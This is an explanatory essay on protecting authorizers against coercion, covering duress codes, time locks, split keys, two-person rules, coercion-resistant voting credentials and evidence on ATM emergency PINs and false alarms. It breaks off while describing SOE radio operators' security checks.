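# Coercion-Resistant Authorization: Duress Codes, Time Locks, Split Keys and Two-Person Rules

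## How coercion of an authorizer works and what a design can change

Coercion-resistant authorization is the part of security design that deals with threats against people who can open, release or approve something. A bank vault, a large payment and a nuclear weapon each depend on an authorizer, a person whose approval, key or code the system needs before a protected act can happen. Locks, passwords and ciphers keep out strangers who lack the secret, but they don't protect against a coercer, someone who uses threats to obtain an approval that the authorizer would otherwise refuse. A vault opens when the authorizer enters the right combination, even if they do so under threat.

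By the 1870s, according to My Time Machines' *A brief history of the time lock industry*, few burglars could still open a good safe before morning, so robbers kidnapped the owner or a member of staff and threatened him at the safe until he dialled the combination. Cryptographers call similar coercion of computer users "rubberhose cryptanalysis", a term *Ask for Alice* (2023) uses to mean physically forcing users to reveal their secrets. Cryptocurrency owners call it the "five-dollar wrench attack". *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) gives the example of a robber who forces an owner at gunpoint to unlock a hardware wallet, the small device that holds the keys.

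Press counts of these attacks are low but rising. The Week, in *'Wrench attacks' are targeting wealthy crypto moguls*, cites Fortune's figures of eight reported cases in 2023 and 24 in 2024. Such counts miss victims who keep quiet. *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, which describes itself as the first comprehensive study of the subject, had to piece incidents together from three kinds of source, including 146 news articles and interviews with victims and experts.

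### Coercion, deception, bribery and legal compulsion

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College discussion of his work, explains that brute force gives the opponent no opportunity to cooperate, while coercion uses threats to change the opponent's incentives. Thieves who drill through a vault door use brute force, but if they make the cashier open it, they depend on his decision. A designer can interfere with that decision, though not by making the door thicker.

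A coercer may want the secret itself, or may only want the holder to use it. *Chill-Pass* (2016), a proposal for a login based on the body's response to music, treats these as two attacks with different remedies. If the login depends on a learned skill that the holder can't describe, the holder has nothing to hand over, but the coercer can still make them log in. To prevent a forced login, the system must detect the holder's stress and refuse an otherwise valid login.

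An attacker can get an approval by deception, without threatening anyone. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Yavas and Brömme (2026), in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3*, describe how a compromised signing interface fed manipulated transaction data to the exchange's legitimate signers, who approved it. The signatures were valid, as they would have been under duress. But an alarm button would not have helped, because the signers did not know anything was wrong.

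A bribed authorizer knows about the attack and wants it to succeed. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) includes a risk model for Revault, a scheme in which several people share control of funds, and lists coercing a participant and corrupting one as alternative routes to the same compromise. It notes that the law can deter malicious employees. The law is a much weaker deterrent for someone held at gunpoint.

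Voting research distinguishes bribery from coercion more precisely. A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot obtain proof of how they voted, which undermines vote buying. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for coercion resistance: voters must be able to defy an active instruction, including an order to abstain, without the coercer being able to check.

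Legal compulsion is different again, because a court that orders a key holder to open a vault doesn't risk arrest and can wait for months. Most of the devices below don't prevent legal compulsion, and their owners usually wouldn't want them to. A bank with a time lock, for example, obeys the order when the lock next opens. The distinction is less clear when a government uses unlawful threats. For design purposes, such a government is a coercer that can wait unusually long.

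### Four ways to defeat a threat

A design can make the authorizer unable to comply. A time lock does this because no code or key opens it before a preset time.

A design can also let the authorizer call for help while appearing to comply. A duress signal is a covert message that the authorizer is being coerced. One form is the panic password, a second password that seems to work normally.

A design can make compliance too slow to be useful to the coercer. A time-delay lock opens only after a fixed wait that begins when someone enters the correct code. A cancellable delay requires a wait between approval and execution, during which someone can stop the act.

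Finally, a design can make one person's compliance insufficient. A threshold scheme requires at least *t* of *n* key holders, in any combination, to act together. A two-person rule requires two qualified people to take part, each able to detect a wrong step by the other. A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with the protected object.

Only the duress signal defends purely against coercion, because it relies on an authorizer who knows about the attack and wants it to fail. Makers sold time locks as protection against kidnapping, but My Time Machines notes that the locks also let a bank share the combination with more employees, since none of them could come back at night and use it. Two-person rules guard against dishonest insiders as much as against threats. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that assigning watchmen and policemen in random pairs limits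 how far they can exploit bribes and protects them from threats.

Deception is the hardest of the four for these devices to counter. Extra signers add little protection if they all read the same falsified screen, and at Bybit the signers had no independent way to check what they were signing. A cancellable delay is more promising if someone uses another source to check the pending act during the delay.

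### What the coercer stands to gain

A simple model shows where each device bites. Suppose the coercer expects to gain

*sV − cF − k*

where *s* is the chance of getting a usable approval, *V* the value of that approval to the coercer, *c* the chance of capture, *F* the cost of capture to the coercer, and *k* the cost of making the attempt. If the result is negative, a coercer who calculates stays at home.

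Suppose a gang is considering forcing one key holder to release $1 million. All the figures here are invented. The gang estimates a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of capture, treats capture as a $2 million loss, and needs $50,000 to mount the attempt. Its expected gain is $800,000 − $200,000 − $50,000 = $550,000. The table shows how each device, taken alone, changes these terms, and gives the value of *V* at which the attempt would break even, (*cF + k*)/*s*.

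| Arrangement (invented figures) | *s* | *c* | *k* | Expected gain | Break-even *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key holder, no device | 0.80 | 0.10 | $50,000 | +$550,000 | $0.31 million |
| Time lock | 0.02 | 0.10 | $50,000 | −$230,000 | $12.5 million |
| Duress signal | 0.80 | 0.50 | $50,000 | −$250,000 | $1.31 million |
| Compulsory delay | 0.50 | 0.30 | $60,000 | −$160,000 | $1.32 million |
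| Two key holders needed | 0.64 | 0.19 | $100,000 | +$160,000 | $0.75 million |
| Three key holders needed | 0.512 | 0.271 | $150,000 | −$180,000 | $1.35 million |

The time lock affects *s*. The duress signal affects *c*, and it must be fairly effective, because with these numbers the gang still profits until the chance of capture passes 37.5%. A delay changes all three terms slightly. In the rows with several key holders, the gang must coerce all of them at the same time, each attempt succeeds or fails independently, and each costs as much as the first. Under these conditions, two holders are too few to deter the gang, but three are enough. If the holders live in one house, the attempts are no longer independent, and most of the benefit is lost.

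The last column matters more than the column of gains. Every arrangement fails if the prize is large enough, and for most the prize doesn't have to be very large. For $10 million, the gang would attack every arrangement in the table except the time lock. Devices that only make the crime riskier are suitable for ordinary sums, but when *V* is very large the design has to bring *s* close to zero.

The value of *F* is also uncertain. In all three of the very costly cryptocurrency thefts that Yavas and Brömme studied, investigators tied the attackers to North Korea. Those thefts did not depend on physical threats, but a coercer with similar backing might care little about losing an agent. If *F* is near zero, a signal that leads only to an arrest will not deter the coercer, so the signal has to bring someone who can stop the act.

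Comparing a coercer's profit with zero is also too simple, because a coercer who finds one target unprofitable may switch to another target, time or method. Criminologists call this displacement. For example, a time lock makes a vault a poor target at midnight, but the vault may still be an ordinary target at two in the afternoon.

### Why being unable to comply can be a strength

Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a person under threat is often better off lacking an option than having it, and that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". A coercer threatens harm in order to change what the other person does. If that person has visibly lost the power to do what the coercer wants, the threat cannot work, and carrying it out would only leave the coercer worse off. Schelling notes that people might evade extortion by conspicuously isolating themselves, getting their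 assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand they use to sign cheques.

Schelling's gentler examples come from institutions. The secret ballot leaves voters unable to prove how they voted, so a coercer cannot punish them based on whether they obeyed, and both sides know it. Some trucks carry a sign reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." He puts the bank's time lock in the same class, along with the university rule that stops instructors from changing recorded grades.

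The argument holds only if the coercer knows about the inability and believes in it before making the threat. Designers who remember only the slogan tend to forget this condition. Schelling calls commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can fully see and understand it. In the model, the coercer acts on an estimate of *s*, so the true *s* can't influence a coercer who hasn't heard of it. This is why the truck carries a sign. A secret time lock protects the vault as well as an advertised one, but it doesn't keep robbers away from the cashier.

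Robbers are harder to convince when the people they threaten have every reason to lie. In 1876 the cashier of a bank in Northampton, Massachusetts, gave his captors a false combination, and they caught the lie by making him repeat it, as Mass Moments' *February 28, 1876* recounts. A robber is more likely to believe that an authorizer can't comply if he can check it himself than if he has to take the authorizer's word for it.

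Schelling also explains how a third party can undo a commitment. He imagines a buyer who bets a third party that he will not pay above a certain price. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment has only moved the negotiation to someone else. An override, meaning an emergency route that skips the normal delay, quorum or presence rule, has the same effect on a security device. If a regional manager can release the lock by telephone, the bank can still open it even though the cashier cannot, and a well-informed coercer will look for the manager or make the cashier call him.

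Real coercers may not reason this way. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented how bargaining went in the Cuban missile crisis and Vietnam because he relied on microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. The criticism has less force for a locked vault, which is a simpler case than a superpower crisis, but it still has some, because a frightened or drunken robber may never read the sign. Schelling himself offered rational calculation as a benchmark for approximating reality, and he listed faulty calculation and an inability to receive messages among the ways people depart from that benchmark.

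### Brief and persistent coercers

The value of any delay depends on how long the coercer can keep up the pressure. *Panic Passwords*, by Clark and Hengartner, contrasts a robber who forces someone to withdraw cash with an employer, an intrusive partner or a union representative who wants to control a vote. The robber is a brief coercer because he has to get away, so freezing the account for longer than he can stay defeats him. The others are persistent coercers who can keep up the pressure for as long as the design makes them wait, so a freeze only postpones their success. In an election, a freeze may even give them what they want, because they can stop a person from voting by making her lock herself out.

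A persistent coercer can also exhaust a defense that relies on a limited supply of decoys. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026) studies a user who hides a real computation on encrypted data among decoys. The user must prepare *L* computations beforehand and cannot make new ones under pressure. Once the coercer has forced all *L* into the open, the user has to reveal the real one or get caught in an inconsistency. The authors regard this limit as inherent in any scheme that fixes its decoys in advance.

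In the payoff model, waiting hurts a coercer who has to hold a hostage, because each hour adds to *k* and to the chance that somebody notices. A threat made from a distance, such as to harm a relative next month, takes almost no effort to keep up. A twelve-hour lock may therefore stop a kidnapper but barely hinder a blackmailer. If the delay is cancellable, the blackmailer can also forbid the authorizer to cancel, so someone the threat does not reach must have the power to stop the act.

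### Protecting the asset and protecting the person

On 7 September 1876 the James–Younger gang rode into Northfield, Minnesota, to rob the First National Bank. According to Minnesota Historical Society's *Northfield Bank Raid*, the robbers ordered the bookkeeper, Joseph Lee Heywood, to open the safe, and he falsely replied that the lock was on a timer. The lock was open during business hours, but the bolts were still in place and made it look shut. OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, the US bank regulator's account, adds that the robbers believed him and never tried the door. They took $26.70 and left $15,000 behind. On the way out, one of them turned back and shot Heywood dead.

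The claim of inability, though false, protected the money as Schelling's argument predicts, but it came too late to protect Heywood. The robbers had already entered, made their threat and spent their effort, and by then two of the gang lay dead in the street. The Minnesota Historical Society's account attributes Heywood's killing to the robbers' fury at their failure, a motive that *sV − cF − k* does not include.

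The model also leaves out the harm to the authorizer, which depends on how likely coercion is and what happens to the authorizer when someone tries it. A device can make coercion less likely but more dangerous when it does happen. A well-advertised time lock should mean fewer robbers, but a cashier who faces one anyway has nothing to give him. A duress signal lets the authorizer hand over what the robber asks for, which is probably safer in the moment, as long as the robber never discovers the signal. Splitting keys among more holders reduces what a coercer gains by threatening any one of them, but it also gives the coercer a reason to threaten more people.

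Whether to favour the safety of the asset or of the person guarding it depends on whether the loss is recoverable. Heywood's depositors had no deposit insurance, and the OCC notes that a bank in Liberty, Missouri, had failed ten years earlier after a $58,000 robbery. A modern bank can insure its cash and tell its staff to hand it over. The two aims are hardest to reconcile when the asset is irreplaceable, because insurance can't replace it.

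## Duress codes that signal for help during apparent compliance

A duress code is a password or PIN that signals duress, so the authorizer gives in and calls for help with the same keystrokes. In 2008, Clark and Hengartner searched for analysis of such codes and found little beyond patents, though they noted that any military work would be classified. Designers still propose such codes. *ARMOR* (2026), a scheme for making passwords harder to crack, suggests a duress version of a user's login that works normally while raising a silent alarm, but doesn't evaluate the idea.

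### What happens when someone enters the code

Clark and Hengartner use the example of an office alarm that an employee must switch off with a four-digit code when entering. Suppose the real code is 4951, the duress code swaps the last two digits, and a robber walks the employee to the keypad.

| Employee enters | What the robber sees | What the system does unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 4951 (real code) | The alarm switches off | Nothing more |
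| 4915 (duress code) | The alarm switches off | Alerts the alarm company or the police |
| Any other number | An error message | Nothing |

Clark and Hengartner call the middle column the observable response and the last column the unobserved reaction. A duress code can change either or both. Here it changes only the reaction, so the robber sees the same thing whichever of the two codes the employee enters.

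Their model assumes a capable coercer:

- He knows how the scheme works, though not the codes themselves.
- He watches what the authorizer types, or makes her reveal a code and types it himself.
- He can make her log in repeatedly, with a different code each time, unless the system prevents it.
- He can make her write down the codes she knows and then pick one at random, so that she no longer controls which one the system receives.

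Many robbers will do none of this. But a duress code that works only against robbers who don't know such codes exist will become less useful as more people install them.

### Why two codes suit a burglar alarm but not a cash machine

The office robber can't get away before the police arrive, so he has to keep the silent alarm from ever going off. Demanding a second code would defeat his purpose, because if the employee enters two different working codes, one of them must be the duress code, which triggers the alarm. She can signal at the first attempt as long as she chooses which code to enter.

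Suppose a robber forces someone to withdraw cash from a machine that issues marked notes when the customer enters a duress PIN. He expects to escape before anyone comes, so he doesn't mind the alarm. He can tell marked notes from clean ones, but only later, so he makes the customer withdraw money twice, using a different PIN each time. One of the two bundles is clean, so the ordinary two-code scheme doesn't stop him from getting clean cash.

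An online election has the same weakness if a coercer needs only one valid vote. He can make the voter cast a ballot with every password she has, and one of those ballots will count. Having a real code and a duress code is enough when one alarm would ruin the crime, but not when the coercer needs only one of the codes to work.

### Choosing at random among disclosed codes

Suppose an authorizer has one real code and *k* duress codes, and the coercer makes her write down all *k* + 1. If nothing on the list marks out the real code, each entry is equally likely to be real. A random choice therefore picks the real code with probability

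*P*(real) = 1/(*k* + 1)

With one duress code (*k* = 1), the office robber would set off the alarm half the time. With four (*k* = 4), the robber would set it off four times in five. Clark and Hengartner thought that even a 50% chance of an alarm would probably deter most people from robbing the office.

The extra codes can matter when the police are slow. The invented gang from the earlier payoff table is after $1 million. If the police catch it 60% of the time when they receive a duress signal and 10% of the time when they don't, the chance of capture with one duress code is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the gang still expects to gain $50,000. Four codes raise that chance to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, and the gang expects to lose $250,000.

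The formula works only if a coercer who sees both codes can't tell which is real. Swapping the last two digits works because either 4951 or 4915 could be the real code. A rule such as "add one to the last digit" fails because a coercer who knows the rule and sees 4951 and 4952 knows that the lower number is real. A coercer can also identify the real code if it matches the owner's birthday.

More duress codes don't help much against the cash-machine robber. If he tries *m* different codes from a list of *k* duress codes and one real code, the chance that one of them is real is *m*/(*k* + 1), which reaches 1 when he has tried them all. With four duress codes, he needs up to five withdrawals instead of up to two with a single duress code.

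### Locking the account or supplying endless codes

To stop repeated withdrawals, a bank could freeze the account after one attempt. But if only the duress code triggers the freeze, the robber can tell which code he was given, and he can threaten to hurt the customer if the account locks. Clark and Hengartner's 2P-lock avoids this by freezing the account whenever someone enters two different working codes within a set period, in either order. Repeating the same code doesn't trigger the freeze. The robber can't tell from the freeze whether the first code was real, and the freeze must last longer than he can risk staying.

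The robber can still pick a code at random, with the odds given above. If he knows that the customer used her real PIN an hour ago and the account locks when she enters another, he can also infer that the second is the duress code. A bank that lengthens the period to catch slower robbers gives them more chances to do this. The customer loses access to her money during the freeze.

Freezing doesn't work against a persistent coercer, who can wait for it to end. Clark and Hengartner instead give the authorizer so many duress codes that she never runs out. In the simplest version, which they call P-Compliment, every password except the real one is a duress code. The coercer also gains little from making her write a list, since she can fill it with duress codes and he can't tell that the real one is missing.

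P-Compliment has no invalid passwords, so a typing mistake sends a duress signal and the user sees no error. A voter could guard against this by voting several times with her real password, since the system ignores any vote cast under a mistyped one. An office with the same scheme would call the police every time an employee mistyped a password.

A better scheme therefore needs a very large number of invalid entries as well as duress codes, mixed closely enough that a typo in the real code usually produces an error. The rule must also be simple enough for a frightened person to apply. Clark and Hengartner describe a scheme that some US government agencies use, in which the right password followed by the wrong PIN signals duress. A mistyped PIN still causes a false alarm, and a forced user has to reveal the password, which leaves the coercer with only the PIN to guess.

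In Clark and Hengartner's 5-dictionary scheme, the real password is five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and an entry that contains a non-word is invalid. If the user's password includes "horse", typing "hprse" produces an error but typing "house" calls for help. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives 25,000⁵ combinations, or about 2⁷³, so guessing the real one is impractical. The user has to remember and type five words at every login, but she doesn't have to memorize a separate duress code that she may never use. Clark and Hengartner expected the scheme to catch most typing errors, but had no data on common mistakes and called for user studies.

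Their 5-click scheme replaces the words with pictures. The user clicks one spot in each of five images, and only certain features count as valid, such as the faces on an album cover or the cars in a car park. Clicking the wrong face or car in at least one image signals duress, while clicking outside the valid features produces an error. The images help the user remember, but they must appear in the same order whatever the user clicks. In an earlier graphical password system, each click determined the next image. That helped users notice mistakes, but a coercer could expose a user who had made up her clicks by asking her which image comes next.

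If the user can reset her password remotely, a coercer can get around all of these schemes by forcing her to give up the information needed for the reset. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to setting and changing codes somewhere the coercer cannot follow, such as a bank branch.

### Why a visible response gives the signal away

Some designs also change what the coercer sees. Clark and Hengartner give the example of a server that holds credit card numbers and returns false ones when it receives a duress password. The coercer may not recognize a false number, but he can demand another password and compare the results. If they differ, at least one set must be false, and he keeps demanding passwords.

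A fixed stock of decoy data only delays the coercer. If the server picks from it at random, the same decoy will eventually appear under two different duress passwords. The real data appears only under the real password, so the coercer can rule out anything he sees under two passwords. To prevent this, the server would need an endless supply of believable decoys, and what is believable depends on the kind of data. Clark and Hengartner left this problem unsolved.

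An error message gives the user away even more plainly. In *On Deniability and Duress*, Specter imagines a border guard who demands a journalist's password, tries the false one she gives him, is locked out and starts beating her. Specter proposes that phones recognize duress fingerprints. The little finger, for example, might reset the phone or unlock it while deleting chosen files. If the phone visibly resets, the journalist's sources may be safe, but the guard knows what she did. Deleting files quietly is safer for her, as long as the guard doesn't know which files should be there. Specter also wants these features in every phone, because unusual security software would make a guard suspicious.

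A coercer may not stop even if the disguise is perfect. In *Rubber-hose resistance?*, an exchange on a cryptography mailing list, one contributor objects that a determined attacker will torture the victim until he reveals the true passphrase, then continue in case there are others. Another complains that deniable encryption, which lets users hide some data behind a decoy, relies on the adversary being either stupid or good. The objection applies to duress codes when the coercer wants information and can't tell whether he has all of it. A victim who has already given up the real code can't prove it. The office robber is easier to satisfy because he can proceed once the alarm switches off.

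### Fake voting credentials

Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2002), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, designed an online election in which voters can give a coercer a working imitation of their voting rights. The procedure has four steps:

1. At registration, each voter receives a secret credential, and officials publish the voter roll with an encrypted copy of every credential.
2. To vote, she encrypts her choice and her credential and posts them to a public board through an anonymous channel.
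3. If someone coerces her, she makes up a fake credential and hands it over. The coercer can vote with it, and she votes with the real one when he isn't watching.
4. At the count, officials shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the roll, without learning whose they are. They drop ballots that match no entry.

A fake credential is therefore a duress code that makes the system discard the vote without the coercer noticing. It requires no rescue, and the voter can make as many fake credentials as she likes.

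Juels and colleagues define coercion resistance with a game in which a coin toss determines what the voter does. Either she gives the coercer her real credential and doesn't vote, or she gives him a fake and votes as she wishes. The coercer can cast ballots and study the bulletin board before he guesses which happened. The system is coercion-resistant if he guesses only negligibly better than someone in an ideal election who sees only the final totals.

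Even the totals can expose a voter. If the coercer has ordered one person to abstain and knows that the other hundred will all vote, a total of 101 shows that she disobeyed. The scheme depends on the coercer being unsure how other people will behave, on a private channel at registration, and on moments when the coercer isn't watching. The work of counting also grows with the square of the number of voters, and Juels and colleagues considered the original version practical only for small elections.

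An alarm company can respond to a duress code in secret, but a verifiable election has to show the public that it counted correctly. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024), in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, found that the step in which officials remove invalid ballots leaks more information than necessary and may endanger coerced voters. The weakness affects every system with the same general structure. They say the earlier definition of coercion resistance was too weak to expose the leak, so they propose one that covers more behaviour, including repeat voting, and prove that a modified scheme, CHide, satisfies it.

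Ordinary voters also have to keep track of which credential is real. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) recruited 150 people in a suburban park in Boston, and 120 of them used a prototype kiosk that issued both real and fake credentials on paper. The two kinds looked alike afterwards, so participants had to mark them to tell them apart. Of these 120 people, 96% understood the purpose of the fakes and 53% said they would create them in a real election, but 10% voted with a fake by mistake.

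In a real election, those mistaken votes would go uncounted without an error message, since any message would also alert the coercer. Mistyping a password under P-Compliment causes the same problem. The participants faced no threats and voted within the same short session, usually about 35 minutes, so the study couldn't show whether people would still know which credential was real months later or with an abusive partner in the room.

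Estonia uses a simpler method that lets people replace a coerced online vote by voting again later. Merino and colleagues think this gives too little protection from relatives, the most common source of coercion in their survey. Of the participants, 15% said a family member had coerced them or someone they knew. A relative can keep the voter's device until voting closes, or cast the last vote himself. Fake credentials protect voters better if they can hide the real credential or keep it on a device the relative doesn't control.

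### Secrets the holder cannot recite

In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) tried to give people a password they could use but not reveal. They relied on implicit learning, the kind that lets someone ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Users play a computer game in which circles fall down six columns, pressing the matching key as each circle reaches the bottom. A 30-item sequence recurs during 30 to 45 minutes of training, and players get better at it, usually without consciously recognizing it.

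To log in, the user plays for another five or six minutes. The game mixes the trained sequence with two unfamiliar ones, and the system accepts the user if

*p*₀ > (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 + *σ*

where *p*₀ is the share of correct key presses on the trained sequence, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares on the other two, and *σ* is a margin that guards against chance. In the first experiment, 35 people averaged 79.2% on the trained sequence and 70.6% on the others.

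The individual results, which matter more for a login, were less clear than the group result. The test reliably detected the training in only 25 of the 35 people. After a week it did so in 15 of 32, and after two weeks a test twice as long did so in 49 of 80. Schneier (2012), in *Implicit Passwords*, liked the direction of the research but doubted that people would spend 45 minutes learning a password and several minutes using it.

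The secret was hard to extract. There are about 248 billion possible sequences, and Bojinov and colleagues consider a coercer who captures 100 users and tests 100,000 sequences on each. Those 10 million trials give about a 1 in 25,000 chance of finding a valid sequence. (The paper prints 2⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 65,000, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) The researchers also tested whether an attacker could reconstruct a sequence from three-item fragments. Participants scored 73.9% on fragments they had trained on and 73.2% on the rest, too small a difference to be useful. The 2014 journal version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* reports that longer fragments reveal some learning, although an attacker would have many more of them to test.

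A coercer can do better by attempting the login himself, which shows him all three sequences. If he can memorize them, he can make a captive play them to find out which one the captive knows, then train himself on that sequence and try again. As a defense, Bojinov and colleagues suggest training each user on four sequences and hiding them among eight unfamiliar ones. If someone performs badly on one of the trained sequences, the system stops showing the others.

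These defenses all assume that the coercer eventually takes the test himself, at an entrance where a guard checks that nobody is using electronic aids. If the system allowed remote logins, he could make the user play and then take over the session, so Bojinov and colleagues require physical presence. But presence alone doesn't help if the coercer can force the user to log in at the entrance, perhaps by threatening someone elsewhere.

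In that situation the user has no covert way to call for help. She can play badly on purpose, but then the login visibly fails. Training her on a second sequence as a duress code wouldn't work either, because she can't choose between sequences she doesn't recognize. *Chill-Pass* proposes stress detection as a remedy, which might expose an insider who falsely claims to have acted under threat. But if the system refuses the user's login because she is frightened, the coercer sees the refusal.

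## What duress signals have achieved in alarms, cash machines and wartime radio

A duress signal can fool the coercer and still fail, because someone has to notice it, believe it and get there in time. The evidence on how people respond to these signals comes mostly from false alarms and one wartime disaster.

### Emergency PINs at cash machines

The Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN of any kind, though there is a persistent rumour that entering a PIN backwards silently calls the police.

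Congress ordered the study in the Credit CARD Act of 2009 and asked the commission, a US consumer-protection agency, to estimate how many crimes an emergency PIN or an alarm button could prevent, how serious those crimes were and what the equipment would cost. Staff sought information from the Department of Justice, the Secret Service, the federal deposit insurer, local police, trade associations, a manufacturer and three patent holders. Three of the four largest US banks also answered questions.

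Nobody had the necessary data. The FBI's robbery figures mostly covered robbers who made bank employees empty a machine, because robbing a customer at one is not a federal offence. Los Angeles police report forms had a box for cash-machine robberies, but it didn't show whether the robber struck before or after the withdrawal. The staff therefore drew no definite conclusions, but they doubted that emergency PINs would achieve much, because the crime is rare, frightened customers may fumble the PIN, police may arrive too late and robbers can wait until the withdrawal is over.

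Bank surveys estimate the crime rate at cash machines at between one crime per million transactions and one per 3.5 million. These figures include every kind of crime, so the robbery rate is lower.

The banks raised the worry about fumbling. Bank of America pointed out that a PIN could have up to 12 digits, which would be hard to reverse at gunpoint, and a robber may mistake the customer's hesitation for stalling. Wells Fargo thought customers were safest if they complied. Because no emergency PIN had ever been used, the staff found no evidence to confirm or refute the danger.

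Reversing the PIN causes some of the difficulty. One four-digit PIN in a hundred reads the same backwards. Joseph Zingher, who patented a reverse-PIN system in 1998, therefore needed special rules for those PINs, which changed 2222 to 3333 and 4334 to 3443. A rival system, ATMOnGuard, avoided reversal by having customers press one extra digit after the PIN to show whether the withdrawal was normal or forced. Neither inventor found a bank willing to install their system, although Zingher offered a free trial in Kansas.

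Justice Department data for 2006 show that police reached 26.4% of reported robberies within five minutes and another 38.9% in six to ten minutes. A robber at a cash machine may need less time than that. If police caught every robber they reached within five minutes and 10% of the others, the chance of capture would be about 34%, below the 37.5% needed to deter the invented gang in the payoff table. A robber after a few hundred dollars should be easier to deter than a gang after a million, if he weighs his chances at all. Federal Trade Commission staff also thought a fast response might discourage robbers from staying to hurt the victim.

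Someone must also be able to receive the signal. Zingher expected burglar-alarm companies to receive it and pass it on, which would take extra time. Illinois's banking regulator found that most police agencies couldn't communicate with a cash machine in real time, and that many emergency call centres accepted only voice calls. If a customer used another bank's machine, both banks' systems would have to recognize her emergency PIN. Zingher estimated the cost at $25 per machine, while the manufacturer Diebold expected it to run into thousands.

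A robber can avoid the system by waiting until the customer has her cash, and research from the 1990s suggested that most robbers already did. The sellers of emergency PINs therefore stressed "express kidnappings", in which criminals take a victim to one or more machines and force her to withdraw money. Kidnappers can't avoid the system in the same way, because the victim wouldn't be making a withdrawal without them. But she may still fumble, the police may still be slow, and the kidnappers can choose between her two PINs at random.

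### False alarms from buttons and keypads

In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo fitted alarm buttons to several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. The buttons produced 500 alarms in less than six months, according to the bank's letter to the Federal Trade Commission. All were false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. If each alarm had the same independent chance of being genuine, 500 false alarms would put that chance below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

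The bank didn't explain what caused the false alarms. In Sharon Hill, Pennsylvania, which required a similar button, most people who pressed it thought it would call customer service. The manufacturer later made the button work only after a customer inserted a card, and claimed that this greatly reduced the problem. It also told victims not to press the button until the robber had left. The Oakland pilot therefore provides a good deal of evidence about visible emergency buttons but little about secret codes.

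Duress codes on alarm keypads also cause false alarms. Police in Hamilton, Ontario, deal with false alarms from duress codes, panic buttons and hold-up buttons every day, according to Hamilton Police Service's *Duress-Type Alarms False Alarm Prevention Tips*. Cleaners and delivery workers type the wrong code, and many users only learn that they raised an alarm when the fine arrives. The False Alarm Reduction Association's *FARA Positions Manual* (2019) explains that a mistaken duress code is dangerous because the alarm is silent. The user thinks she has only switched the system off, while armed officers may be on their way to what they believe is a hostage-taking.

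How a duress code is formed affects how well it works. Some alarm panels used to treat the normal code plus one as a duress signal. Security Sales & Integration's *SIAC*, a trade-press article, reports that the industry has since dropped that rule under a standard called CP-01. Swapping the last two digits is harder for a coercer to recognize, but users often do it by accident, so Hamilton Police Service recommends a separate code. A separate code is harder to enter by mistake but easier to forget, and the same police force warns that people under duress often forget how to send the signal.

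Some police forces won't send officers to an ordinary burglar alarm until a witness or camera confirms a break-in. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* reports that alarm calls typically fell by around 90% in cities that adopted this policy. These cities exempt duress alarms because police can't realistically confirm one before sending officers. Salt Lake City instead charges for false duress alarms.

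The False Alarm Reduction Association wants alarm companies to restrict duress codes to customers with an extreme need, and to phone the site before calling the police. Phoning would catch many mistakes, but it makes a silent signal easier to detect. A robber who hears the phone ring just after an employee uses the keypad may guess why, and the employee may have to answer in front of him.

### Why a rare signal loses its audience

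US police responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, most of them from burglar alarms, and 94% to 98% of alarm calls were false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. An emergency PIN at cash machines could produce an even higher share of false alarms, because forced withdrawals are so rare.

Let *r* be the share of transactions in which someone is robbing the customer, *h* the chance that a robbed customer manages to signal, and *f* the chance that any other customer signals by mistake. The chance that a signal is genuine is then

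*P*(robbery | signal) = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If *r* is one in a million, the high end of the bank estimates, and half of all victims manage to signal, 100 million transactions would include 100 robberies and 50 genuine signals. The table shows the results for different invented error rates.

| Customers who signal by mistake | False signals | Genuine signals | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
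| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 50 | 83% |

Most duress signals would be genuine only if customers sent them by mistake in fewer than one in two million transactions. If they did so in one in 10,000, police would answer 200 false calls for every real one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing estimates that a false burglar alarm takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers. If false duress calls took as long, police would spend about 133 officer-hours on them for each genuine call.

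Officers who keep answering false duress alarms will probably start to hurry less. The False Alarm Reduction Association warns that officers can be in danger if they assume the next call is also false. Victims also have less reason to risk sending a signal if police respond slowly. If fewer victims send signals while false alarms continue, an even smaller share of signals will be genuine.

### The captured radio operators of the Special Operations Executive

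During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into occupied countries to organize sabotage and resistance. Each radio operator had a security check, a deliberate error to include in messages. Captured operators could eventually agree to transmit for the Germans, as long as they left out the check to warn London. The Germans caught many agents, so London had reason to take such a warning seriously.

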